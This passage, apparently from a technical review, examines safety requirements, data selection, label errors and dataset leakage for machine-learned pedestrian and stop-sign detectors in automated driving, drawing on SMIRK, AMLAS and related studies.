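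SR3 sets a limit in metres, but the score uses IoU to assess box placement, and IoU compares areas in the image. A predicted box with half the true area, centred on the sign, has an IoU of 0.5 and counts as correct at the usual threshold. If the software estimates a sign's distance from the size of its box, this error makes a sign 40 metres away appear about 57 metres away. Keeping the error below 1.2 metres at that distance would require an IoU of about 0.94. At 10 metres, 0.80 would be enough, so no single IoU threshold matches a fixed limit in metres. A system that measures distance by radar or lidar would depend less on the size of the box.

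To justify the IoU threshold, Paterson and colleagues propose calculating distances from the development images to show that any box below the threshold also violates SR3. This would show that the threshold is not needlessly strict. To show that it is strict enough, the team also has to show that any box more than 1.2 metres out of place falls below the threshold.

They also write that a single value can rarely define safe performance and that a team must consider several metrics. This is good advice, but their example does not follow it. Hawkins likewise warns that a team using a composite score must understand how the score reflects each of its parts. Mean average precision helps developers compare candidate networks. To decide whether to accept a network, a team can test SR1, SR2 and SR3 directly at the confidence threshold the car will use, with separate results for near and distant signs.

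### Checking the requirements

Simulation can show whether a set of requirements is strong enough, provided that the simulated detector makes realistic mistakes. A simulated car whose detector misses 5% of frames at random would stop at practically every sign. If the detector instead misses every frame of 5% of signs, the car would drive through one sign in 20. Both detectors satisfy SR1 when testers pool the frames from all signs, so a careful team would simulate both.

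Expert review needs fewer resources than simulation and can catch omissions that a simulation would reproduce. Borg and colleagues ran a Fagan inspection, a formal review with fixed steps, on SMIRK's requirements. Each reviewer received a checklist and a perspective suited to their expertise, then read the document alone and noted problems. Two weeks later the group met to compare findings. The lead authors revised the document, and the reviewers who had found problems checked the corrections.

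Because the reviewers worked alone first, the team could also estimate how many problems they had missed, using a method called capture-recapture. If one reviewer finds ten problems, another finds eight and four are the same, the estimated total is 10 × 8 / 4 = 20. The two have found 14 between them, so about six remain. The estimate is too low if some problems are hard for everyone to see. The SMIRK inspection led to two more robustness requirements, that the detector must work for pedestrians of any size and of any appearance.

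### SMIRK's hazards and requirements

A workshop for SMIRK identified two hazards: *missed pedestrian*, where the system fails to brake for a person, and *ghost braking*, where the car brakes when it should not. Borg and colleagues rated the severity of a missed pedestrian as very high, but its controllability as high too, because the driver can still brake. Ghost braking can also be fatal, and the driver can do almost nothing to counteract it. The controllability rating for missed pedestrians assumes a driver who is watching the road, unlike the operator in Tempe.

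SMIRK has one safety requirement for both hazards, which is to start emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The team split this into two requirements for the learned component. The component must identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios when the radar reports less than four seconds to a collision, and it must reject false positives that do not resemble the training data. The second requirement does not cover harmless objects that do resemble the training data, which could still cause ghost braking. Only the numerical limit on false positives, the third of six performance requirements, covers them.

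| No. | Requirement for the pedestrian recognition component | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identifies pedestrians with an accuracy of 93% | Within 80 m |
| 2 | Misses no more than 7% of pedestrians | Within 50 m |
| 3 | Produces no more than 0.1% false positives per image | Within 80 m |
| 4 | In 99% of sequences of five images, recorded at 10 per second, misses no pedestrian in more than one image | Within 80 m |
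| 5 | Places pedestrians within 50 cm of their true position | Within 80 m |
| 6 | Processes at least 10 images per second | Not applicable |

"Accuracy" is an awkward term in the first requirement because it normally includes true negatives, which testers can't count in object detection. If it means recall, the first two requirements complement each other. The first allows the detector to miss 7% of pedestrians overall, and the second prevents those misses from concentrating in the nearest 50 metres.

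The fourth detection requirement is the most demanding. It limits consecutive misses by requiring that at least 99% of five-image sequences contain at most one miss. A detector that misses 7% of images independently would fail, because only 95.8% of its sequences would meet that limit. To pass, its miss rate would have to fall to just under 3.3%. A detector whose misses come in runs could lose a pedestrian for a whole half-second in up to 1% of sequences and still pass. The 99% applies to all sequences pooled together, so if fewer than 1% of them show a particular kind of pedestrian, the detector could miss that kind every time and still pass.

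Four robustness requirements extend the detector's task to every situation in the ODD and to pedestrians of any upright pose, size and appearance within 50 metres. "Upright" excludes someone sitting or lying on the road. These requirements set no numerical performance targets, so testers have to combine them with the performance requirements and check each group of pedestrians separately.

Most of the performance figures come from earlier work, not from a calculation of acceptable risk for SMIRK. The 93% comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance, and Borg and colleagues checked it in a feasibility analysis and later in system tests. They adapted other requirements from Gauerhof and colleagues' 2020 study of pedestrian detection at crossings. Reusing figures is reasonable for a demonstrator and makes comparison easier, but it doesn't establish how many collisions a 7% miss rate would cause.

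The four-second trigger also came from an earlier system, and the team checked it by calculating braking distances at different speeds. At the ODD's top speed of 70 km/h, a car covers 78 metres in four seconds. To stop within that distance, it has to brake at 2.4 m/s², or at 2.8 m/s² if recognising the pedestrian takes half a second. A modern car on dry asphalt can brake at about 8 m/s² and would stop in about 24 metres, so the trigger leaves a wide margin. At ten images per second, the car travels less than two metres between images, and Borg and colleagues conclude that faster processing would hardly shorten the stopping distance.

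The check assumes a stationary pedestrian, but the ODD also includes people moving at nearly 15 km/h. Someone running towards the car at that speed would be about 94 metres away four seconds before the collision. The performance requirements apply only within 80 metres, so they don't cover the first 0.6 seconds of those four. The braking margin makes this harmless here, but a system with weaker brakes or a higher top speed would need the two sets of requirements to match.

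Outside SMIRK's ODD, an early trigger would cause unnecessary braking. Real pedestrians often walk towards a road and stop at the kerb, and a car that brakes four seconds before a predicted collision would brake for many of them. SMIRK avoids this only because the pedestrians in its ODD never change speed or direction.

### Deriving a miss rate from a crash rate

The missing calculation, from an acceptable crash rate to an acceptable miss rate, is the subject of work by Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*. They treat the acceptable probability of a crash caused by misperception as a budget and divide it among dangerous situations. For each situation,

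P(crash) = P(situation) × P(dangerous misses, given the situation) × P(crash, given both).

The middle term depends on the perception network. The team splits it by conditions that affect perception, such as crowded scenes, then relates a dangerous sequence of misses to the miss rate in single frames. Engineers can use this to derive a required miss rate from a target, or an upper limit on crashes from a measured miss rate.

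In the case study, a car travelling at up to 40 km/h approaches a stopped car. A lidar-based detector examines ten frames per second, and a tracker keeps a detected object until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. Calculations and simulation showed that, in the worst case, interrupting braking for 0.48 seconds leads to a crash. That is five frames. A crash therefore takes at least 14 misses, nine before the tracker drops the stopped car and five more while braking is interrupted, out of no more than 55 frames in one approach.

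The detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary test frames and in 4.5% of 67 frames of crowded scenes. To allow for sampling error, Salay and colleagues raised these rates to 6.7% and 11.0%. With independent misses at a rate p, the probability of at least 14 in 55 frames is

Σ C(55, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 14 to 55,

where C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 55. This comes to about 1 in 87,000 for ordinary scenes and 1 in 490 for crowded ones. Weighted by how common each kind of scene is, the limit is about one dangerous sequence in 10,000 approaches.

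The team assumed a stopped car at every intersection, with intersections 500 metres apart, and counted every dangerous sequence as a crash. Under these deliberately pessimistic assumptions, the limit corresponds to one crash in about 5,000 kilometres, far worse than human drivers manage. Nearly nine-tenths of the limit comes from crowded scenes, where the sampling error is large because there are only 67 frames. A single recall figure would not have shown this. More frames of crowded scenes might lower the limit a great deal without any change to the detector.

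The calculation assumes that misses are independent, which Salay and colleagues consider appropriate for typical cars but not for unusual ones. If the detector misses an oddly shaped car once, it will probably keep missing it. Suppose one stopped car in 1,000 is of a kind the detector never recognises. These cars alone would cause ten times as many dangerous sequences as the calculated limit, but would add only 0.1 percentage points to the single-frame miss rate. Unusual objects therefore need a separate calculation, based on how often the vehicle encounters them.

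*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the template, earlier used for lidar, to a camera-based detector in the same situation. Again, nine misses lose the track and five more cause a crash. The paper treats a miss as hazardous only if the object is inside a region of interest in front of the car.

Recent work often restricts requirements to the objects that matter. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) argues that existing metrics don't measure the safety of a whole perception system because they leave out how critical each object is and the conditions around it. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) defines a safe zone around the vehicle from its speed, steering angle, braking distance and size. A majority of independent perception paths must confirm each object in that zone by comparing its class, distance and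 bounding box. The car can check this requirement while driving, without labels, but the check can't catch a pedestrian that every path misses, because there is no object to confirm.

### Human vision as a yardstick

A robustness requirement must state how much fog or blur a network should tolerate. In *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2020) proposed using the range that people tolerate and tried the idea on an object detector. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into precise requirements with data from about 2,000 participants.

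They altered photographs in eight ways, including frost, blur, brightness and noise, and measured how much each alteration degraded the image on a scale from 0 to 1. The scale is based on a standard measure of how much visual information survives, so the same value should mean a similar loss whatever the alteration. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and decided whether it showed a car. The threshold was the point at which their accuracy fell significantly, which was 0.84 for frost but only 0.48 for random colour changes.

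A network must be at least as accurate on images altered up to that threshold as on the originals. A related requirement, consistency, is that the network should not change its answer when people would not change theirs. This requirement has its own threshold. Testing it requires no labels because testers only compare the network's outputs with each other.

None of the 13 image classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. Many came close, including one widely used network whose accuracy fell from 99.5% to 99.1% with added noise. The test is strict, since a network has to show no loss even after an allowance for sampling error. Some networks trained on small, low-resolution images did much worse, losing up to eight percentage points.

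The method lets a team writing requirements replace vague terms such as "medium fog" with a measured limit and a reason for it. It works only alongside an absolute requirement. In an example from the paper, a network satisfies the accuracy requirement even though it recognises only a third of the original images and a third of the altered ones. The thresholds also apply only to similar images and the same task. On the low-resolution images, the threshold for frost dropped to 0.61. The 2022 experiments tested only the classification of still images as "car" or "not car", so a pedestrian detector would need new experiments.

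Human vision is also a debatable standard for safety. People crash in fog, and a requirement that ends where human vision fails sets no target beyond that point. A driver also watches a scene for much longer than 200 milliseconds, so the thresholds may be lower than an attentive driver could handle.

### What a specification leaves out

All these methods depend on someone having thought of the relevant condition. Abrecht and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a single intersection. A description for planning can list the lanes, signs, traffic lights and road users, but one for a camera must also cover lighting, weather, colours and textures, and the possible combinations of pixels are practically infinite. An ODD can therefore only be a coarse description in human terms. Abrecht and colleagues recommend using it to decide where and when to record data, so that the recordings also capture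 details nobody specified. Real roads provide more of these details than a test track or a simulator.

They also describe how the intended, specified and learned behaviour of a network can differ. In the stop-sign example, the designers intend the car to stop wherever a stop sign applies, including one held up by a road worker. If the requirements and the data mention only signs on posts, the specification already differs from the intention, and tests written from it will not reveal the difference. The network may then learn a third behaviour, such as treating any red octagon as a stop sign, including one painted on the back of a lorry. Two networks with the same loss can have different weaknesses of this kind, because the data and the loss function do not fully determine what a network learns.

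More thorough analysis reduces the gap but can't close it. Hu and colleagues used a checklist of 1,470 ways computer vision can go wrong and found 954 that could apply to changes in a single image, but they had the resources to test only eight alterations. Language models may help with the search. *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* (2025) tests systems that retrieve passages from safety standards and derive requirements from them. In an example about cameras in rain, ordinary retrieval gave an answer consistent with the passages it found, but the evaluation marked those passages as irrelevant. An engineer would still have to check the source of each suggested requirement.

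ISO/PAS 8800 deals with the remaining gap partly through traceability and reporting. As Hawkins explains, each refined requirement must trace back to a safety requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a known cause of errors. If the network meets its requirements only in some conditions, its developers must report this to the team responsible for the vehicle. For example, if the stop-sign detector works in medium rain but not in heavy rain, the vehicle team could lower the car's speed in heavy rain, use a map to predict where stop signs are likely, or remove heavy rain from the ODD.

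## Data selection: coverage, labels and separation

A sign detector learns to handle heavy rain from images of signs in heavy rain, however carefully the team words its requirements. In practice, the data therefore specify what the network should do, and their gaps and errors will probably lead to errors in its behavior.

### Four tests for data

*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2021) sets out the four tests that AMLAS uses. Data are *relevant* if they match the vehicle's sensors and ODD, *complete* if they span the conditions in the ODD and their combinations, *balanced* if they contain enough of each class and feature, and *accurate* if the measurements and labels are right. For each test, the table gives a useful requirement and a weak one that a team can't check or can meet without achieving much. The useful balance requirement is an illustration,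 and the others are shortened from Paterson and colleagues and Borg and colleagues.

| Test | Useful requirement | Weak requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | All road signs in the images are signs found on UK roads | The images are sufficiently representative of the vehicle's camera |
| Completeness | The images show pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 metres | The images show pedestrians with different levels of occlusion |
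| Balance | At least 2,000 stop signs in the images are partly hidden | The data include both positive and negative examples |
| Accuracy | Each box contains the whole pedestrian and is at most 10% larger than necessary in either dimension | Each box contains the whole stop sign |

Nobody can check whether a dataset is "sufficiently representative" without a measure of representativeness. Borg and colleagues deliberately removed the word "sufficient" from the completeness requirements they adapted from earlier work. But requirements without that word can still be met by inadequate data or labels. Two levels of occlusion would count as "different levels", one image of an empty road would count as a negative example, and a box around the entire image would contain the whole stop sign.

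The useful requirements also have limits. A label that is 10% too large in both dimensions has an IoU of 0.83 with the correct box. That is good enough for a test with a threshold of 0.5, but too coarse to check the 1.2-metre limit for a stop sign 40 metres away, which can require an IoU of about 0.94. The requirement on UK signs doesn't cover their position. In Paterson and colleagues' example, the images come from Germany, so the team has to remove signs that British roads don't have. But Germans drive on the right, so most of the remaining signs stand to the right of the road, and a detector could learn to expect them there.

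Completeness depends on how well the data cover the world, whereas balance depends only on the numbers within the data set. A data set with equal numbers of stop signs and give-way signs is balanced, but it is incomplete if all the stop signs are in towns. For balance, Paterson and colleagues require an equal number of every sign in the Highway Code, the UK's road rules. To achieve this, they merge rare wildlife warnings into a single class and discard surplus speed-limit signs. This may help training, but it gives a deer warning as much weight as a stop sign, even though missing a stop sign is far more dangerous.

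### Covering 1,728 combinations

Under Paterson and colleagues' completeness requirement, the data must include samples of each viable combination of the six stop-sign conditions. Rain, fog and glare have four values each, while ambient light, obscuration and damage have three, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. With 100 images of each, the team would need 172,800 images of stop signs, and a detector for ten types of sign would need ten times as many.

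The word "viable" allows the team to exclude some combinations, but this requires care. Excluding glare in the dark would remove 432 combinations, a quarter of the total, even though the headlights of oncoming cars cause such glare.

Full coverage of the table doesn't ensure that the data include conditions missing from the table, such as snow on the sign, or that the examples within each combination vary. A hundred frames from one drive past one sign would fill a cell, but the network would learn little from them about other signs.

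Pairwise coverage needs far fewer kinds of image. It requires every value of one condition to appear at least once with every value of each other condition, for example heavy rain with minor damage. The six conditions have 183 such pairs. One image contains 15 of them, so about 20 well-chosen kinds of image can cover them all. But these images miss many combinations of three or more conditions. There are 847 triples, and 20 kinds of image can contain at most 400 of them. A missing triple may matter. Paterson and colleagues single out the combination of fog, a partly hidden sign and low light as particularly challenging.

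Borg and colleagues used pairwise coverage to reduce 2,430 combinations to 25 scenarios for SMIRK's system tests. These scenarios can't cover every pair, although they describe the coverage as complete. The tests vary six pedestrian figures and five walking directions, which makes 30 pairs, and each scenario contains only one of these pairs. The published list covers 21. Some of the missing pairs may be impossible in combination with other settings, but a child running straight towards the car is possible, and no scenario includes it.

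Risk-weighted coverage focuses data collection on conditions where errors are most likely to hurt someone. Abrecht and colleagues describe risk as exposure times severity, and point out that rare, severe events can affect safety as much as frequent, milder ones. A team can therefore collect many images of hidden signs in dark fog and few of damaged signs in sunshine. The weakness of this approach is that it depends on the team's own risk estimates. If the team wrongly rates a combination of conditions as negligible, it collects no images of that combination, so no test will reveal the mistake.

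These methods work best together. Pairwise coverage can set a minimum, risk can determine where to add more data, and ordinary recordings from real roads can supply details that nobody listed. Plots of image counts for each value and combination of values help to find what is still missing. Ashmore and colleagues also recommend looking for large regions without any samples, because the network has no training data near an input from the middle of such a region.

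Engineers need to list equipment faults separately from conditions in the operating environment. Ashmore and colleagues distinguish a fly on the camera lens, which belongs to the operating environment, from a cracked lens, which is a system failure. Engineers can identify equipment faults by examining the system's design for failures that would alter the images. They will usually have to simulate the effects, because few teams want to collect driving data with broken cameras.

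### More rare cases than the road provides

Data collected according to risk does not reflect how often things occur on the road. People in wheelchairs, for example, are a small share of pedestrians, so a representative sample contains few of them and gives the network little to learn from. Abrecht and colleagues call the result of over- and undersampling an "adjusted exposure", in which the number of images of each kind depends on severity as well as frequency.

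This changes the meaning of an average score. Suppose a detector misses 1% of people on foot and 20% of wheelchair users, and that wheelchair users make up 0.5% of the pedestrians it will meet but 20% of those in the test data. On the test data it misses 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20% = 4.8% of people. On the road it would miss about 1.1%. To get from one to the other, testers weight each group's miss rate by its share on the road:

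miss rate on the road = Σ (share of group g on the road) × (miss rate in group g).

The correction works only if the team knows each group's share on the road and if the images within each group are typical of that group. If the team collected only the hardest wheelchair images, the 20% would be too high.

The 1.1% would also be a poor guide to safety on its own, because it hides a group that the detector misses one time in five. Out of 10,000 pedestrians sampled as they occur on the road, about 50 would be in wheelchairs, too few for a precise miss rate. The enriched data would contain 2,000. (How many images a given failure rate needs is a question for testing.)

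Paterson and colleagues want the development data to be balanced and complete, but they expect the verification data to over-represent realistic cases that are likely to cause problems. They recommend collecting these cases with an "adversarial mindset". Because the verification data is deliberately hard, a team that quotes its score on that data as the expected performance on the road will underestimate how well the network handles ordinary driving.

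Abrecht and colleagues warn that adding training data for under-represented cases may change how well the network handles the others, so testers should compare performance on every group before and after. Repeating the same 50 wheelchair images gives them more weight in training but doesn't add variety.

Finding more of these images is now largely a search problem. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes a "data flywheel" in which software flags images where the network seems to have made a mistake or a label looks wrong, people relabel them, and developers retrain the network. Vision-language models, which relate images to text, can help pick out recordings worth labelling. Planners can also choose routes that fill the remaining gaps in as few kilometres as possible.

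The survey, by engineers at the chipmaker Qualcomm, puts Tesla's collection at over nine billion miles of supervised driving. Waymo uses a separate "critic" model to flag poor driving in more than 100 million autonomous miles. But high mileage does not guarantee coverage, and a data flywheel can only collect cases that something flags. If a network misses a pedestrian without any sign of uncertainty, and neither another sensor nor a person reacts, the image stays unflagged in the archive with millions of others.

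### How wrong the labels are

An image of a wheelchair user is useful only if someone has labelled the person correctly. Labels are often wrong in KITTI, a widely used set of street images published in 2012. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, relabelled the pedestrians in 1,497 of its images. Several annotators drew boxes around every human they could find. Then at least 11 people judged whether each box contained a real human and what the person was doing. Their answers gave each box a soft label, which is the probability that it contains a pedestrian, instead of a yes or no.

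The original labels listed 896 pedestrians. Penquitt and colleagues found 228 more with no box and 156 with a badly placed one, excluding very small figures and regions that KITTI marks as unlabelled. Even among pedestrians at least 40 pixels high with a soft label of 0.8 or more, 42 had no box and 87 had a badly placed one.

In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) extended the work to seven KITTI classes and three other data sets, including Cityscapes, another collection of street scenes. The table gives the errors they found in KITTI and Cityscapes as a percentage of the number of original labels. "Clear" objects are at least 40 pixels high and have a soft label of 0.8 or more.

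| Error | KITTI, all objects | KITTI, clear objects | Cityscapes, all objects | Cityscapes, clear objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No box | 57.4% | 2.4% | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| Misplaced box | 18.1% | 5.5% | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| Wrong class | 2.6% | 1.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

KITTI's rate of missing boxes falls from 57.4% to 2.4% when the definition of a missing box changes, so a label error rate means little without its definition. Most of the missing objects are small, partly hidden, or in regions that KITTI's labellers deliberately left out. Whether these omissions matter depends on the vehicle. In SMIRK's images, a person 1.75 metres tall and 80 metres away is only about 20 pixels high. Training a detector on KITTI for such a task would teach it to ignore people it is required to find.

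Labelling errors affect cars as well as pedestrians. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) carefully relabelled 97 KITTI images, adding 430 boxes (nearly all for cars), adjusting 494 and removing 41.

Label errors also distort comparisons between detectors. On KITTI's original labels, RT-DETR-L, a detector trained on them, scored a mean average precision of 78.5%, against 29.2% for Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector that finds objects from text descriptions. On the new labels, RT-DETR-L fell to 27.3%, while Grounding DINO rose to 39.4%. Many of Grounding DINO's apparent false positives were probably real objects that the original labels had missed. A team choosing between the two on the original labels would have picked RT-DETR-L, which better reproduced the labellers' omissions. Penquitt and colleagues conclude that rankings remain largely stable across their four data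 sets, but the order of these two detectors reversed on KITTI.

Tools can find some label errors by running a detector over the images and comparing its boxes with the labels. Reviewing every disagreement on KITTI would uncover nearly all the errors, but fewer than 2% of the disagreements are label errors, so a person would check about 56 boxes for each one found. Ranking the disagreements by the detector's confidence works much better. At the best setting on KITTI, 57% of the boxes proposed for review were real errors, and they included 62% of all errors. On Cityscapes the figures were 28% and 44%. Three specialised tools did worse than this simple ranking on every data set, although earlier studies had reported good results with artificial errors.

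In the 2025 experiment, the detectors missed up to 66% of the faulty pedestrian labels under the loosest definition. A detector can't flag a missing label for a person it doesn't detect. If the team checks the labels with a detector similar to the one it is developing, the remaining label errors will therefore tend to involve the people its own network misses.

Penquitt and colleagues found that low-quality strategies for correcting the label errors proposed by a tool added more errors than they removed. Asking 11 people "Is this a pedestrian?" took a total of 38 seconds of work per box but introduced several hundred new errors. Splitting the question in two and asking more people when they disagreed gave better labels. The most thorough version took about 125 seconds per box, on top of about 104 seconds to create the box. At those rates, labelling the roughly 63,000 objects now known in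 KITTI would take about 4,000 hours.

Even careful labellers can disagree. Ashmore and colleagues give the example of a person walking astride a bicycle, who could be labelled a pedestrian or a cyclist. The team has to settle such cases in its labelling instructions, and its choice has to suit the software that uses the resulting classifications, as the accident in Tempe showed. For especially sensitive work, Ashmore and colleagues suggest a small group of in-house labellers instead of a crowd.

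Paterson and colleagues train their labellers and check a random sample of the finished boxes. This check finds boxes that are too large or have the wrong class, but it can't find a stop sign that has no box. Missing boxes are the most common error in most of these data sets, so reviewers also need to search a random sample of whole images.

### Bias, domain mismatch and synthetic images

A selection of data can be biased even if every label is correct. Abrecht and colleagues use "bias" to mean imbalances that give the network unintended properties. These can come from the world, where wheelchair users are rare, or from decisions such as where to record. Ashmore and colleagues give the example of data from volunteers, who may nearly all be between 20 and 40. Counting ages would easily reveal this imbalance, but how it affects the network and how to correct it remain an open problem. Abrecht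 and colleagues cite an experiment with artificial images in which the pedestrians' attributes strongly affected how well a detector found them, so testers need results for each group.

Domain mismatch is a difference between development data and operational data caused by how the team captured or made the data. The scenes can differ, as when the team uses images of German roads in place of British ones, or the pixels can differ because the camera has changed. Paterson and colleagues accept images from another camera because its performance is comparable and its resolution is identical. This is weak evidence, because two cameras with the same resolution can differ in noise, colour processing, lens distortion and mounting height. A better check would be to record a few hundred scenes with the vehicle's own camera and test whether a detector trained on the old images makes more errors on the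 new ones.

According to Abrecht and colleagues, images from several cameras can also be an advantage because they add natural variety to training data and can serve as a robustness test. But if none come from the camera that the vehicle will use, neither training nor testing will reveal how that camera's images differ.

The same problem is more acute with synthetic images. They are attractive because they can show dangerous situations without endangering anyone. Abbaspour and colleagues mention Adver-City, a simulated data set that recreates hazardous road layouts from real accident reports and adds intense glare and heavy fog. They also report growing use of generative "world models", such as NVIDIA's Cosmos, which learn to produce plausible driving scenes instead of following rules written by programmers.

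In Paterson and colleagues' example, the team finds too few images of heavy rain and fills the gap with synthetic ones. If nearly all the heavy rain in the training data is synthetic, the network can learn to handle only the simulator's rain, which may lack spray from other vehicles or drops on the lens. The network would still score well on more synthetic rain, so testing it that way wouldn't reveal the problem. To reduce the risk, the team can save its few real images of heavy rain for testing and include synthetic images of dry weather in training, so that images that look artificial don't always show rain.

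To justify synthetic images more directly, a team can recreate some real recordings in the simulator and run the same detector on both versions. If the detector misses the same signs at the same distances, the simulator is probably good enough for that purpose. Similar average scores are weaker evidence, since the detector could be missing different signs in each version. The comparison covers only conditions for which real recordings exist, and teams rarely need a simulator for those. According to Ashmore and colleagues, verifying complex simulations and proving that synthetic data suit the real domain are both open challenges.

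Reused data can also be sabotaged. An attacker can create a backdoor by adding manipulated images to a public data set, so that a network trained on those images misbehaves when a certain pattern appears. Detecting such tampering reliably is another open problem, so Ashmore and colleagues advise obtaining data from trustworthy sources and protecting them in transit.

### Leakage between data sets

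Even relevant, well-labelled test data are misleading if they nearly duplicate the training data. The simplest way to cause this is to divide a video's frames at random between training and testing. At ten frames per second, a pedestrian walking at one metre per second moves only ten centimetres between frames. If 80% of the frames go to training and the rest to testing, 96% of the test frames will have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. Assigning each recording as a whole to either training or testing avoids this problem.

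Near-identical images can also come from separate recordings or from different public data sets. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) finds leakage in most of the visual data sets it examines, and shows that networks memorise near-identical images as well as exact copies. It recommends removing leaked images from the training set or, if that is impossible, from the test set. For driving data, *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) uses perceptual hashing, which gives similar images similar short codes. It tests the method by copying test images into the training set, a tenth of the test set at a time, and comparing the codes of every training and test image.

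Hashing may not detect that two pictures show the same junction if they were taken in different weather. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) measured the geographic overlap between training and evaluation samples in two driving data sets. In nuScenes, which covers about five square kilometres of Boston and Singapore, 79% of validation samples and 86% of test samples lie within five metres of a training sample. In Argoverse 2, from six US cities, the figures are 45% and 42%.

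Networks that draw a map of lanes, road edges and crossings from camera images can score well by recognising a building and reproducing the map that went with it in training. On new splits that kept training and test locations apart, some methods lost more than 45 points of mean average precision. The new splits also changed several conclusions about which designs worked best.

The original splits were meant for detecting moving objects. They are more defensible for that purpose because the same pedestrian is unlikely to be on the same corner in another recording. But stop signs stay in place, so a detector could learn that a particular red-brick house has a stop sign in front of it, and this would count as a success in a test at the same junction.

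The remedy is to divide the data by place. The new nuScenes split leaves only about 1% of validation and test samples within five metres of a training sample, and it keeps the mix of weather, time of day and neighbourhood similar in all three sets. A stricter version reserves whole cities or districts for evaluation. Cityscapes, for example, assigns each city to a single set. The right version depends on the claim the team wants to support. If a shuttle will only drive one route, testing on that route is legitimate as long as the safety argument is limited to that route.

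Reusing a test set leaks information even when its images are separate from the training images. Suppose a team tests 20 candidate networks on the same 1,000 pedestrians, and each network would find 93% of pedestrians in the long run. If their errors are independent, the best score will be about 94.5% on average, purely by chance. Networks trained on the same data make similar errors, so the effect is usually smaller in practice, but it grows with every round of adjustments.

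Abrecht and colleagues give the example of machine-learning competitions, where the organisers hide the test set but entrants learn something about it from each score they receive. Research they cite suggests that this leakage doesn't necessarily lead to the wrong choice of network, but that it can still make the scores unreliable. The release decision should therefore be based on the verification data, and a log of every evaluation lets an assessor check that those data have not influenced the choice of network.

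### SMIRK's data

SMIRK's developers could produce all their data with scripts, so they had unusual control over coverage and separation. They used eight pedestrian figures from the simulator's catalogue and ran 616 scenarios with each, for a total of 4,928 runs. In 560 of the 616 scenarios, the pedestrian crosses the road from the left or right, at one of four speeds, seven angles and ten distances from the car. In the other 56, the pedestrian moves along the road towards or away from the car. A further 100 runs show five simple shapes, such as cones and cubes, crossing the road. The simulator labels every pixel, which avoids most human labelling errors, though one stray pixel can make a bounding box too large.

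The scripts don't fully meet the data requirements. One requirement covers pedestrians at every speed from standing still to running at 15 km/h, but the scripts use only 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres per second, so no pedestrian stands still throughout a run. To support their claim of completeness for this requirement, Borg and colleagues plot box shapes, which show a variety of arm and leg positions. A count of runs at each speed would have revealed the gap. The car also never moves during data collection, although SMIRK's task is to brake a moving car.

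The developers divided the figures among the three data sets, so that no pedestrian or shape appears in more than one:

| Data set | Pedestrians | Shapes | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business casual, man in business clothes | Cylinder | 1,868 |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual | Sphere, cone | 1,272 |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes, child, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid | 1,888 |

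This separates the data more strongly than a random split would, because memorising the three development figures doesn't help a network in the later tests. About 80% of the development data went to training and 20% to validation, and the developers kept all frames of a sequence together. However, the same three figures appear in both parts, so validation can't show how the detector handles new people. All three data sets also share the same kind of road and green fields, so the tests don't show how it handles new places. This is acceptable only because SMIRK's ODD includes no other setting.

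To judge the balance of the data, Borg and colleagues compared them with Swedish statistics on collisions between vehicles and pedestrians:

| Group | Population | Accidents | Fatal accidents | SMIRK's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 0–19 | 23% | 27% | 12% | 12.5% |
| Men aged 20 and over | 39% | 31% | 57% | 50% |
| Women aged 20 and over | 38% | 42% | 31% | 37.5% |

They aimed for a mix similar to that in fatal accidents, then raised the share of women to reduce possible gender bias. Basing the mix on fatal accidents gives weight to severity but halves the share of young people compared with all accidents. With only eight figures, each share can change only in steps of 12.5%. The catalogue limits the mix further because every child in it is a boy and every road worker is a man.

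The comparison also applies to the data as a whole, but the detector was trained on only part of them. The three development figures are two men and a woman. Keeping the child for verification is a demanding test of whether the detector can generalise. It would be a strange way to build a safe detector, though, and a team developing a real product would want different children in each data set.

The developers' main lesson about simulated data concerns negative examples, the objects that a detector should not mistake for pedestrians. Camera footage of a real road already contains lamp posts, bins, bushes and advertisements. In SMIRK's simulator, objects appear only if a script adds them, and the background hardly changes apart from moving clouds. The network could therefore do well in training by treating anything upright on the road as a person.

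About 2% of the development images contain no pedestrian. Most of these show an empty road, and 0.23% of the development images show a cylinder. Borg and colleagues found that the detector needed the cylinder images to tell pedestrians from simple shapes, but it later misclassified some cones and spheres as pedestrians, so one kind of negative example was not enough. The researchers consider it an open question how to specify negative examples for simulated data.

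## Training: choices that affect safety and how to justify them

Two teams that train on the same images can end up with detectors that miss different people, because each team chooses its own architecture, starting weights, loss function, image alterations, stopping point and confidence threshold, and picks one network from many candidates. AMLAS calls for a model development log that records each decision and the reason for it. Paterson and colleagues also accept reasons other than safety, such as reuse or interpretability, as long as the team shows that the choice doesn't stop the network from meeting its safety requirements.

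The table lists the choices that Borg and colleagues made for SMIRK. The log entries in the last column would let an assessor check each choice, and they go beyond what AMLAS prescribes.

| Choice | SMIRK | Useful log entries |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | YOLOv5s, unmodified | Alternatives, known weaknesses, time per image on the vehicle's hardware |
| Starting weights | Random, no pretraining | Source, version, what the team knows about the earlier training data |
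| Loss function | YOLOv5 default | Any weights for severity, results for each group with and without them |
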